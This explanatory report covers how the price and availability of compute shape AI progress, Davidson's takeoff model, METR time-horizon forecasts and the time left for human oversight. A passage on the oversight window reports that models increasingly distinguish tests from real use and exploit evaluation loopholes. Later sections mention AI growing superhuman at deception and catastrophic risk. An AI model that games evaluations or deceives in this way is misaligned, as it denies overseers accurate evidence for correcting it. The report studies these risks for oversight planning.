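# How compute cost and availability affect the pace of AI progress and the time available for human oversight

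## What compute is and how its price affects the time for oversight

Compute is computing capacity for artificial intelligence (AI). It consists of the specialised chips that do the arithmetic, the data centres that house them and the electricity that powers them. Developers use compute to build and run AI systems, and it is their largest expense. The amount of compute they have and its price affect how fast AI improves. They may also affect how carefully developers choose what to build, and how much time people have to test a new system, understand what it can do and fix any problems.

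### Chips and what developers use them for

An AI chip performs a very large number of simple calculations at once. These are counted in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's GPUs, which descend from graphics cards, but Google and Amazon also design their own. By the end of 2025, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a primer from the research group Epoch AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the leading chips. A single chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven.

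Whether compute is scarce or abundant depends on how much developers want to use, so it can be scarce even while the stock of it grows fast. A number of chips that is enough one year could be too few the next. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, yet leaders at most major AI companies say they want more chips than they can get. In late 2025 the tightest constraint on supply was perhaps the fast memory that sits beside each processor, which mostly comes from three companies.

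Developers use compute in three ways. Training compute is used to produce one particular model. In the first stage, pre-training, the model processes enormous amounts of text and other data while an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Developers then refine the model, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

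Research compute goes into experiments to find better ways to build models, including small trial runs and models that are never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of that spending went to the final training runs of its released models. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. Experiments' share of the operations performed is probably somewhat lower than their share of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

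Inference compute is used to run a finished model, for customers or inside the company. It grows with the number of users and how heavily each uses the model. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, explained in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that if ten times more people used AI ten times more heavily, they would need close to 100 times more compute. Customers and researchers compete for the same chips. At Anthropic, researchers get more of them. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that the company's compute bill was $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026 and that less than a third of it went to serving customers.

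The distinction between research and inference compute is also becoming less clear. A coding agent that writes a researcher's experiment uses inference compute to do research. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of such agents, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month.

### Four meanings of cost

People who say that compute is getting cheaper or dearer may have any of four prices in mind.

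The purchase price per unit of performance is what a buyer pays for a given amount of computing speed. Nvidia's flagship chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but the later chip did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Epoch AI found that, across all the main chips sold between 2023 and 2025, a dollar bought about 49% more performance each year. The gain was close to nothing until the middle of 2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled as a new generation of Nvidia chips took over the market. Tom Davidson's model of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from partial to very high ability, uses this kind of price.

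Many developers rent, however. OpenAI owned little AI compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI. A chip's hourly rent depends on demand that month, and it can rise even as the chip ages. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) used a trading platform's figures to report that an H100, the 2022 chip, rented for $3.28 an hour on 7 September 2026, up from $2.69 a month earlier. By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported falling rental rates. Epoch AI's series on purchase prices stops at the end of 2025, so it does not cover the same months. But the two prices have different causes, since better chip designs lower purchase prices while a rush of customers raises rents.

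The total cost of a training run depends on rent and on the size of the run. Denain and Wu use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × rent per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves in practice, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, at 30% utilisation, needs about 9.4 million chip-hours, which cost $19 million at $2 an hour. If the next run uses four times as much compute and the rent falls by a quarter to $1.50, the run costs $56 million, about three times as much.

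The last price is that of a model's output, which is what a customer pays for an answer of a given quality. It has fallen fastest. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a fixed score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming dropped by a factor of five to ten each year. They also point out that much of the improvement in top scores came from using more expensive models, so the best available answer did not get cheaper at nearly that rate. Output prices can fall while rents rise. If rent goes up by 22% and a better method halves the computation needed for each answer, the answer still costs 39% less to produce.

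Spending on compute has risen even as its price has fallen. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) called this a case of the Jevons paradox, in which a lower price increases use so much that total spending rises. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023, and almost $10 billion from July to September 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026).

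The price that matters for oversight depends on the activity. The cost of a whole training run limits who can train the largest models. The price of renting compute affects whether a company runs one more experiment, and the price of AI output determines how many AI agents a company can afford to use as researchers or as monitors of other AI systems.

### Effective compute

Algorithmic progress means better methods that let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, which has an effect similar to owning more chips. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some base year. A developer with 4 times as much compute and algorithms that are 6 times as efficient has 4 × 6 = 24 times as much effective compute. In orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, that is 0.60 + 0.78 = 1.38.

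Both numbers are close to published estimates of a year's growth. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), gives about 4 times a year for the compute in the largest training runs and cites an estimate of 6 times a year for algorithms. Its own figure for effective compute is a more conservative 10 times a year, rounded down from the 11.25 it gets by multiplying 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for algorithms. Over three years, growth of 10 times a year compounds to 1,000 times, while growth of 24 times a year (4 × 6) compounds to nearly 14,000 times.

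Effective compute measures an input, and Genewein and colleagues leave open whether capability rises in proportion to it or much more slowly. The two factors may also depend on each other, because developers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) therefore counts experimental compute separately from training compute. If the supply of new chips stopped, the factor of 6 might not hold.

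### The oversight window

The oversight window is the time between a sign that an AI system may be dangerous and the last moment at which people can still act on it. Within that time, testers have to find out how far the dangerous ability goes. Someone has to interpret the results and check, among other things, whether the test measured what it was meant to measure. A company or a government then has to decide what to do, and engineers have to correct the problem by retraining the model, adding a safeguard to it, restricting its use or withdrawing it.

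How long this takes varies, and testing is getting harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Testing also takes compute, and longer tasks take more. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that a fixed compute budget cuts off the longest tasks first and can make a model look weaker than it is. Decisions are also slow because evidence about risks comes in slowly while the systems improve quickly. Officials may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma".

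In a hypothetical case, a test on 1 January finds the first sign of a dangerous ability. At the current pace of progress, a model that people could no longer correct would arrive twelve months later. Testing takes three months, interpretation two, the decision two and the correction three, so the work ends on 1 November with two months to spare. If capability advanced twice as fast, that model would arrive on 1 July, when officials would be halfway through their decision and nobody would have begun the correction.

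| What changes | Window (months) | Work (months) | Time to spare (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Capability advances twice as fast | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| Same, and testing and correction take half as long | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| Same, and all four steps take half as long | 6 | 5 | 1 |

More chips could plausibly halve the time needed for testing, and perhaps for the correction. They do less to speed up a board meeting or the passing of a law, and in this example those slower steps are enough to miss the deadline. But the window doesn't have to shrink, because if better tests reveal the danger at an earlier stage of development, people can still have their twelve months even at double speed.

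A doubling is a realistic figure. Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly in late 2026 as a year before, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The figure comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an outside evaluator to which Anthropic gave unusual access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A company's pace of development is also only a rough guide to how soon a dangerous ability will appear.

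AI companies might also be able to delay the next advance until oversight is ready. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Companies would adopt common limits on capability, and each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Slow testing would then delay the next model instead of reducing the time left for oversight.

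### Two claims to test

The first claim is that a developer who is short of compute has to select projects, cut waste and deliberate before each run. This is plausible for a company that rents compute by the hour and sees a bill for every experiment. A company that owns its data centre saves very little by leaving the chips idle, because most of the money is already spent. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The owner is restrained instead by the other work the same chips could be doing, and may not be restrained at all if no other work is waiting.

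The second claim is that abundant compute shortens the oversight window. This is true only if extra compute makes capability advance faster and the four steps of oversight don't keep up. The second condition may not hold, because abundant compute also allows more tests and more monitoring. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, scarcity could make developers more careful even if abundance did not harm oversight.

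Much of the evidence for the scarcity claim concerns efficiency, which differs from both selectivity and caution. A laboratory might have ten planned experiments and enough chips for four. It becomes more efficient if its engineers rewrite the code so that all ten fit, it is selective if it runs only the four most promising, and it is cautious if it holds one back because it cannot yet tell whether the resulting model would be safe. A selective laboratory may well drop a safety test to make room for the experiments that raise capability fastest. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* makes a similar distinction, with separate measures for how the company allocates its compute and how well it oversees its AI agents.

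"Scarcity fosters innovation," John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution wrote in 2025, arguing that Chinese companies cut off from advanced chips had found ways to train models with much less computing power. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, quotes him and accepts that the shortage pushed some companies towards efficiency, but denies that having less compute is an advantage. Villasenor expected China to eventually make its own leading chips and combine them with the efficient methods. If it does, a shortage that slowed progress at first could speed it up later, because the efficient methods would get more out of the new chips. There would then be less time for oversight than if the shortage had not led to better methods.

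## Compute price in Tom Davidson's takeoff model

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) forecast how long takeoff would last, measured as the time between AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can automate all of them. His median estimate was about three years. He built on Bio Anchors, a 2020 report in which Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers would have enough compute to train human-level AI, and also accounted for the work that AI systems would themselves do to improve AI.

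The model has an explicit term for the price of compute, so it can give a rough estimate of how much longer takeoff would last if compute stopped getting cheaper. Some of its inputs are now out of date, especially the one for algorithmic progress.

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any work that the human brain does or that someone could in principle do remotely. That includes part of a plumber's job, such as working out what is wrong with a pipe. He weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. AI can "readily" automate a task if doing so would be profitable, organisations could make the necessary changes within a year, and there are enough chips to run enough copies of the AI to replace the people.

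Takeoff therefore starts with AI that could add roughly $10 trillion a year to the world economy and ends with AI that could do everything people do with their minds. Both points are defined by what AI could do, and companies might take much longer to put it to use. Davidson admits that starting at 20% is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving cars might reach 5%, while at 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

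### The effective compute gap

Davidson's best guess is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, takes 10,000 times more effective compute to train than AI that can do 20% of them. He calls this ratio the effective FLOP gap and considers anything from 10 to 100 million plausible. He assumes that enough compute could have trained AGI even with 2020 methods, and his median estimate of the amount needed is 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP. AI that can do 20% of tasks would then need 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP.

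Davidson acknowledges that the evidence for the size of the gap is weak. He first set an upper limit of nine orders of magnitude, because he judged that 300 times more compute than the largest training run of the time, or about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, would still not get AI to 20%. He then looked at how much language models had improved with scale. OpenAI used about 300 times more compute to train GPT-3 than GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough to cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude.

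Comparing human brains suggests a smaller gap between the training compute AI needs to do 20% of tasks and what it needs to do all of them. Among humans, a 10% bigger brain is associated with about 5 more IQ points. If that relationship held much further, a brain ten times bigger would add about 120 points, which seems like enough to get from 20% of tasks to all of them. An AI model ten times bigger might need 100 times more training compute, so the gap would be about two orders of magnitude. But this reasoning treats intelligence as a single scale, and AI can be far better than people at some tasks and hopeless at others, which would widen the gap.

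### Spending, cheaper compute and better algorithms

Developers cross the gap by increasing the effective compute in the largest training run, which is the product of three quantities:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Since the quantities multiply, their growth rates in orders of magnitude add. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, contain rough estimates of each rate for the decade before he wrote them and for takeoff.

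| Driver | Past decade (orders of magnitude a year) | During takeoff (orders of magnitude a year) |
|---|---|---|
| More spending | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Cheaper compute | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Better algorithms | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.3 |

A rate of 0.1 means a dollar buys about 26% more computation each year, and 0.2 means about 58% more. Davidson expected both hardware and algorithms to improve twice as fast during takeoff because AI would do some of the research. He expected spending to grow more slowly as developers reached the limits of their budgets and of the world's supply of chips.

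In the full model, spending on the largest training run depends on world spending on AI chips and the share of those chips the run uses. World spending doubles about every three years once investors "wake up" to AI's potential, which Davidson assumes happens when AI can automate 6% of tasks. The share can grow much faster, roughly tripling each year until it reaches a cap. Most of the model's takeoffs of less than a year happen when the gap is narrow and the share is still small. A developer could then cross most of the gap by moving existing chips onto one very large training run, without waiting for compute to get cheaper.

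Hardware research makes compute cheaper in the model. Davidson estimated from historical data that each doubling of cumulative spending on this research leads to about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, a 32-fold improvement. The equivalent figure for algorithms is 1.25 doublings. But cumulative spending on hardware research had recently grown by only about 5% a year. Even if annual spending began growing by 17% a year, cumulative spending would take about eight years to reach a growth rate above 10%. So FLOP per dollar at first doubles only about every three years.

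The model does not include a market in which demand could raise the price of compute. In a footnote to the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson writes that strong demand for AI chips could drive prices back up "somewhat" and that he had not analysed by how much. He was not very worried about the cost of running AI. A chip rented for $1 an hour at the time, and about ten of them could match a common estimate of the human brain's computing speed, so an AI worker might cost $10 an hour. Ten of the newer, faster H100s would have cost about $33 an hour in September 2026, which is still cheap for a professional's work. The number of chips available might matter more than their price, and Davidson expected chip supply to be the main limit on how many AIs people could run.

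### How AI labour speeds up research

Suppose AI can do half the tasks in a research project. The human researchers can then concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of it, so output at least doubles. It could rise further because there may be far more AI workers than there were people, but the tasks that only people can do still hold the project back. How much they hold it back depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With Davidson's best guess, automating a fraction *x* of tasks multiplies output by an amount between

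1 ÷ (1 − *x*) and 1 ÷ (1 − *x*)<sup>3</sup>

Output rises by a factor of 2 to 8 when AI does 50% of the tasks, and by a factor of 1.25 to about 2 when it does 20%.

AI research may also be easier to automate than most work. In his post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses that AI will have automated 20% to 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research by the time it can do 20% of cognitive tasks in the whole economy. He expects this to make AI research about 1.3 to 1.8 times faster.

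In the model, AI workers improve chip designs, which makes compute cheaper, and they improve algorithms, which gets more out of every chip. Both increase the effective compute in the next large training run. The resulting AI can do more of the research, and the same chips can run more copies of it. Automation also makes the economy grow faster, which leaves more money for chips. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives the mathematical version, which has separate equations for the production of goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each takes capital, labour and effective compute as inputs, and the results determine what is available in the next time step.

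In Davidson's simulations, this makes the price of compute fall faster and faster. Ten years before full automation, FLOP per dollar takes a median of 3.1 years to double. Two years before, it takes 1.2 years, and one year before, it takes less than four months. The rate of 0.2 in the slides is therefore an average over a period in which the real rate would change a lot.

The feedback also makes takeoff much shorter. Davidson's simplest calculation, which assumed no help from AI, gave about eight years. Modelling human investment more carefully, with more bottlenecks, raised that to twelve. Adding AI labour then reduced it to five.

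Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. The median takeoff was 2.9 years, and the middle 80% of results ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years. The median was lower than five years partly because many of the simulations had a smaller gap. A different version of the model, in the mathematical description, has a median of 3.6 years.

### What cheaper compute contributes

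With the rates from the slides, the time needed to cross a gap of four orders of magnitude is

4 ÷ 1.3 = 3.1 years

If compute stopped getting cheaper and nothing else changed, the total rate would drop to 1.1, and the time would be

4 ÷ 1.1 = 3.6 years

So takeoff would last nearly seven months longer. A twelve-month oversight window would grow in the same proportion, to about fourteen months. The extra time would be useful to testers, but it is small compared with the uncertainty about the size of the gap. At 1.3 orders of magnitude per year, crossing a gap of one order of magnitude takes nine months, and crossing a gap of eight orders takes more than six years.

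A one-off rise in price has a smaller effect. If the price of compute doubled and spending stayed the same, the largest training run would be half as big, a loss of 0.3 orders of magnitude. At a growth rate of 1.3 orders of magnitude a year, developers would make that up in about three months. If the 22% rise in H100 rents were permanent and developers didn't increase spending, it would delay them by about 24 days.

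These calculations leave out most of compute's effects. Above all, cheaper compute also lets developers run more experiments and more AI workers, and both speed up algorithmic progress. It is therefore unrealistic to set the contribution of cheaper compute to zero and leave the 0.8 for algorithms unchanged.

| Hypothetical case | Total rate (orders of magnitude a year) | Length of takeoff (years) |
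|---|---|---|
| Rates from the slides | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Compute gets cheaper twice as fast | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Compute stops getting cheaper | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Same, and algorithmic progress slows from 0.8 to 0.6 | 0.9 | 4.4 |

In the last case, takeoff lasts 16 months longer than with the original rates, and slower research accounts for more than half of the delay. The fall to 0.6 is only an illustration. The actual slowdown in algorithmic progress would depend on whether research is limited by a shortage of workers or of experiments.

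AI workers may be plentiful by the time a developer trains AGI. Davidson's best-guess inputs imply that the world will then have enough compute to run about ten trillion copies of it. If compute were twice as expensive, there would still be five trillion, and the difference would probably matter little to a field that then had tens of thousands of human researchers. Compute for experiments is a tighter limit. The model treats it like machinery in a factory, so no number of AI workers can fully make up for a lack of it in software research.

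Cheap compute can also make up for a smaller training run. Many models do better if they can think for longer, for example by writing 100 solutions to a problem and choosing the best. Davidson suggested that a developer might train a model with a tenth of the training compute that AGI would otherwise need, then give it 100 times more thinking time to compensate. He thought this could shrink the training run needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000. When his takeoff model includes this tradeoff, its best-guess date for AGI is about five years earlier. Developers can only afford 100 times more thinking time if inference compute is cheap, so a high price would limit this tradeoff.

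Developers would probably change their spending too. If they spent more in response to a higher price, the delay would be shorter than calculated. Without that extra spending, seven months is probably too low an estimate of the delay if compute stopped getting cheaper.

### Why AGI can come earlier when takeoff is slower

In the model, if the compute needed for AGI stays the same, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but AGI arrive sooner. AGI arrives sooner because AI reaches 20% of tasks earlier, and so starts to help with research earlier.

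In a simplified example, AGI needs 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP of effective compute and the largest training run so far used 10<sup>26</sup>. Effective compute grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year until AI can do 20% of tasks, and by 1 a year after that.

| Gap (orders of magnitude) | Years until AI can do 20% of tasks | Length of takeoff (years) | Years until AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 16 |
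| 6 | 8 | 6 | 14 |

With the wider gap, takeoff lasts two years longer and AGI comes two years earlier. The effect is stronger in Davidson's own model, where shortening takeoff by two years delays AGI by about three years.

In Tom Davidson's takeoff model, cheaper compute speeds up growth both before and during takeoff, so AGI comes earlier and takeoff is shorter.

For oversight, the length of takeoff may matter more than the date of AGI. Davidson argues that a slower takeoff gives researchers more time to study systems that resemble dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. It also allows more warning shots (clear early evidence of a risk), which could persuade companies and governments to act together. In the example, choosing the narrower gap based only on the date of AGI would shorten takeoff by two years.

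The length of takeoff is a poor measure of the time available for human oversight. Davidson says his framework cannot predict when AI will become superhuman at deception or understand its own situation. Either could happen before AI can do 20% of tasks, or long afterwards.

### Criticisms and replies

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an expert reviewer called the draft close to the best anyone could do with this kind of analysis, but compared the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750. The reviewer's most serious objections were to the evidence for the gap. Davidson had looked partly at how much compute AI needs to go from beginner to expert within a single field, but takeoff depends on the difference between the easiest valuable task for AI and the hardest one, which may be in completely different fields. The reviewer also thought that several of Davidson's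 estimates were lower limits. Averaging them makes the gap look too small, so if the rest of the model is right, takeoff could be slower than he forecast.

The reviewer found it confusing that a smaller gap leads to later AGI, and asked Davidson to point this out wherever it came up. The logic holds if everything else stays the same, but it may not. If later tasks are hard because companies struggle to fit AI into their work, the same problem would make early AI less useful to researchers, and AGI might not come sooner.

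The model's code also uses the gap to set the compute requirements for AI that can do less than 20% of tasks, so a wider gap lowers those requirements. With AGI at 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP and a gap of four orders of magnitude, AI that can do 5% of tasks needs about 10<sup>30.6</sup> FLOP. If researchers discover that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than they thought, while the requirement for 20% stays at 10<sup>32</sup>, the requirement for 5% falls to 10<sup>29.5</sup>, about twelve times lower, and investors recognize AI's potential sooner. A discovery about the hardest tasks alone should not lower the requirement for easier ones, though the design has some justification, because if the harder tasks vary widely in difficulty, the easier ones may too.

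Davidson's model also has no delay between developing an AI system and using it. The reviewer pointed out that research can speed up without limit only if this delay shrinks towards zero, because each improvement has to be in use before it can help with the next. Davidson replied that his definition of "readily" already allows up to a year for adjustments, which makes the gap smaller. The reviewer doubted that a smaller gap was always a good substitute, since the course of takeoff might look completely different.

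Davidson also expects delays to be short in AI research and chip production, where they matter most, because these areas face fewer regulations than products for the public and have no customers to win over. This is a good reply about the speed of research, but it does not account for the months a long training run takes.

Davidson adjusted his own forecast for what the model leaves out. He generally lengthened takeoff by about 30% to allow for delays, and added about ten percentage points to the chance that it would last less than a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump. His median stayed at three years, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. These figures allow for ordinary testing before release but not for an unusually large effort to slow down, such as holding a system back for more than six months out of caution.

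Slow adoption of AI by companies would not necessarily help oversight, because it would also delay the economic effects that might alert the public, while developers go on improving their systems in private. Davidson thought it plausible that AI would be able to wipe out humanity before it was actually adding $10 trillion a year to the economy. If so, people waiting for a visible economic shock would have no time to act.

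The reviewer also objected that Davidson multiplies hardware by algorithms to get effective compute, so a better algorithm helps by the same factor however much compute a developer has. The reviewer cited measurements of two language model designs, the LSTM and the transformer that replaced it. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, so that doubling its compute helped as much as multiplying the LSTM's by about 2.3. If future algorithms improve in the same way, doubling the price of compute would reduce effective compute by closer to 0.36 orders of magnitude than 0.3. However, this evidence comes from a single change of design, and the reviewer extrapolated it across twelve orders of magnitude.

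### What later work changed

The reviewer also complained that nobody had tested the model against events. By 2026 there was enough data for a partial test. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compared Cotra's and Davidson's inputs with measurements from Epoch AI, using an earlier analysis by John Crox. Both forecasters had been close on how much companies would spend and how quickly compute would get cheaper. But they had put algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, far below the measured figure of about 200%. Alexander estimates that effective compute grew 10.7 times a year, against a forecast of 3.6 times.

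Davidson had known this input was cautious. Most measurements in particular fields showed algorithms doubling in efficiency every one to two years, but he followed Cotra in assuming 2.5 years because progress towards AGI might be slower. He warned that a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years and shorten takeoff. When Crox put the newer figures into the model, its estimate for AGI moved from the early 2040s to 2030.

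The worked example holds up better than the forecast date. A doubling every 2.5 years is 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, but Davidson's slides used 0.4 for the past decade, and Alexander cites a measured 0.48. The rate for cheaper compute also looks reasonable. Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year for 2023 to 2025 is 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, between Davidson's rates for the past decade and for takeoff.

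Newer models have replaced other parts of Davidson's model. Davidson simply assumed that investment would speed up after investors recognized AI's potential. In *Comments from Ryan*, a review of Epoch AI's later model GATE, Greenblatt thought that GATE better showed how companies could earn money from automation and invest it in more chip factories. AI's commercial success then makes compute more abundant, which could shorten takeoff even if the price of each chip stayed the same.

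*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) extrapolates from the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, rather than estimating the compute needed for AGI by comparison with the brain. It also starts takeoff at a different point, when AI can do all of a developer's coding, and ends it at superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, who helped create the model, gave a 60% chance that this takeoff would last less than three years. His forecast cannot be compared directly with Davidson's three years, because Davidson's takeoff ends at AGI, and he expected superintelligence to follow within another year.

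In most of their simulations, more than half of the progress towards AGI comes from better software. Compute still limits the pace of that progress, because a developer has only so much of it for experiments. As AI takes over more of the coding, further improvements in coding help less, and the AI has to become better at choosing which experiments to run.

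## Progress when training compute grows slowly: a 2025 forecast and the 2026 Claude models

If better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments need compute, AI should improve more slowly once growth in a developer's compute slows. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimated the delay in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, published in November 2025. Using OpenAI's projections of its spending, they forecast that AI able to do month-long software tasks would arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the trend at the time suggested.

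In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations each, fewer than outsiders had assumed. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI. This may be evidence that AI can improve quickly without much growth in compute, although Kaplan's figure covers only the training of individual models, and a company's experiments can use far more.

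### Time horizons

A time horizon describes an AI system by the length of the tasks it can do. METR collects tasks in software engineering and research, measures or estimates how long each one takes a skilled person, and has AI agents attempt them. If an agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, its 50% time horizon is two hours. Its 80% time horizon is shorter, because agents are less reliable on longer tasks.

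METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4 and 320 minutes (5 hours 20 minutes) for Claude Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from just under three hours to about twelve. Of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest.

From 2019 to 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, a little more than tripling each year. Compute also grew at a steady rate over those years. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker asked how a slowdown in compute growth would affect the growth of the horizon.

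### How the forecast ties progress to compute

The model has two equations. The first makes the time horizon a function of effective compute:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

Here *Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute and *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

growth rate of *A* ∝ *E*<sup>λ</sup> ÷ *A*<sup>β</sup>

*E* is research compute. The exponent λ reflects how much extra experiments help, and β reflects how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose a company doubles its research compute and then holds it there. Algorithms improve faster at first, but researchers use up the easier ideas and progress slows again. To keep algorithms improving at a steady rate, the company has to keep adding research compute. In the long run, the two growth rates settle into a fixed ratio:

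growth rate of *A* = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of *E*

Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for this ratio at OpenAI. Each doubling of research compute would then eventually make algorithms about 1.9 times as efficient. If training compute and research compute grow at the same rate, the two equations combine into one:

growth rate of *Y* = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of compute

γ, estimated at 0.454, measures how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute. At that value, ten times more effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times longer. Since γ and λ ÷ β are constants, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If compute grows fourfold each year, these values make the horizon double every 6.8 months, very close to the trend METR measured.

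Some of that agreement may be luck, because the estimate of γ comes from only two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer trained the different sizes in its family with nearly the same methods, so the differences between them come mostly from compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizons within the families, and 95% after a correction for models with a poor balance between size and training data. The line flattened slightly for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues call the results broadly consistent with their theory but not decisive.

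The second equation matters more. It has no term for research labour, so algorithms can improve steadily only if research compute keeps growing. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI finds better algorithms, those algorithms make it a better researcher, and progress accelerates without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out research labour is contestable, and that their forecast would become inaccurate once such a feedback loop began.

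Another version of the forecast includes the contribution of human researchers. OpenAI's staff had been growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, and when the forecast accounts for this, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI could make research labour grow much faster than hiring does. If research labour grew tenfold each year, then under the same equation time horizons would double about once a year even if compute stopped growing.

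The historical data cannot show whether the assumption is right, because compute, staff and time horizons all grew steadily together. A model in which researchers account for most of the progress could fit the same trends.

### How long the delays would be

Whitfill and colleagues estimated dates by converting OpenAI's spending projections into operations, assuming that FLOP per dollar would keep improving at its 2018 to 2025 rate. In this projection, OpenAI's compute grows at about the old rate until roughly 2028 and then slows.

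| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | about 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | about 4 years |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | about 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the work towards them falls in the slow period. If time horizons double every seven months until the start of 2028 and every fourteen months after that, a milestone two doublings beyond the level reached at the start of 2028 comes 14 months later than it would have without the slowdown, and one six doublings beyond comes 42 months later.

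The delays would be longer if additional compute helped less and less, as the flattening among the largest Llama and Qwen models might suggest. When the three researchers allowed for this, the delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven.

For oversight, the timing of the slowdown matters as much as its size. The slowdown would give people years more to prepare for AI that can do month-long tasks, but almost no extra time to prepare for systems that arrive before 2028.

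### What Kaplan disclosed

Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude have typically been too high. Many of the models took "considerably less" than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post. The post also relays a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training.

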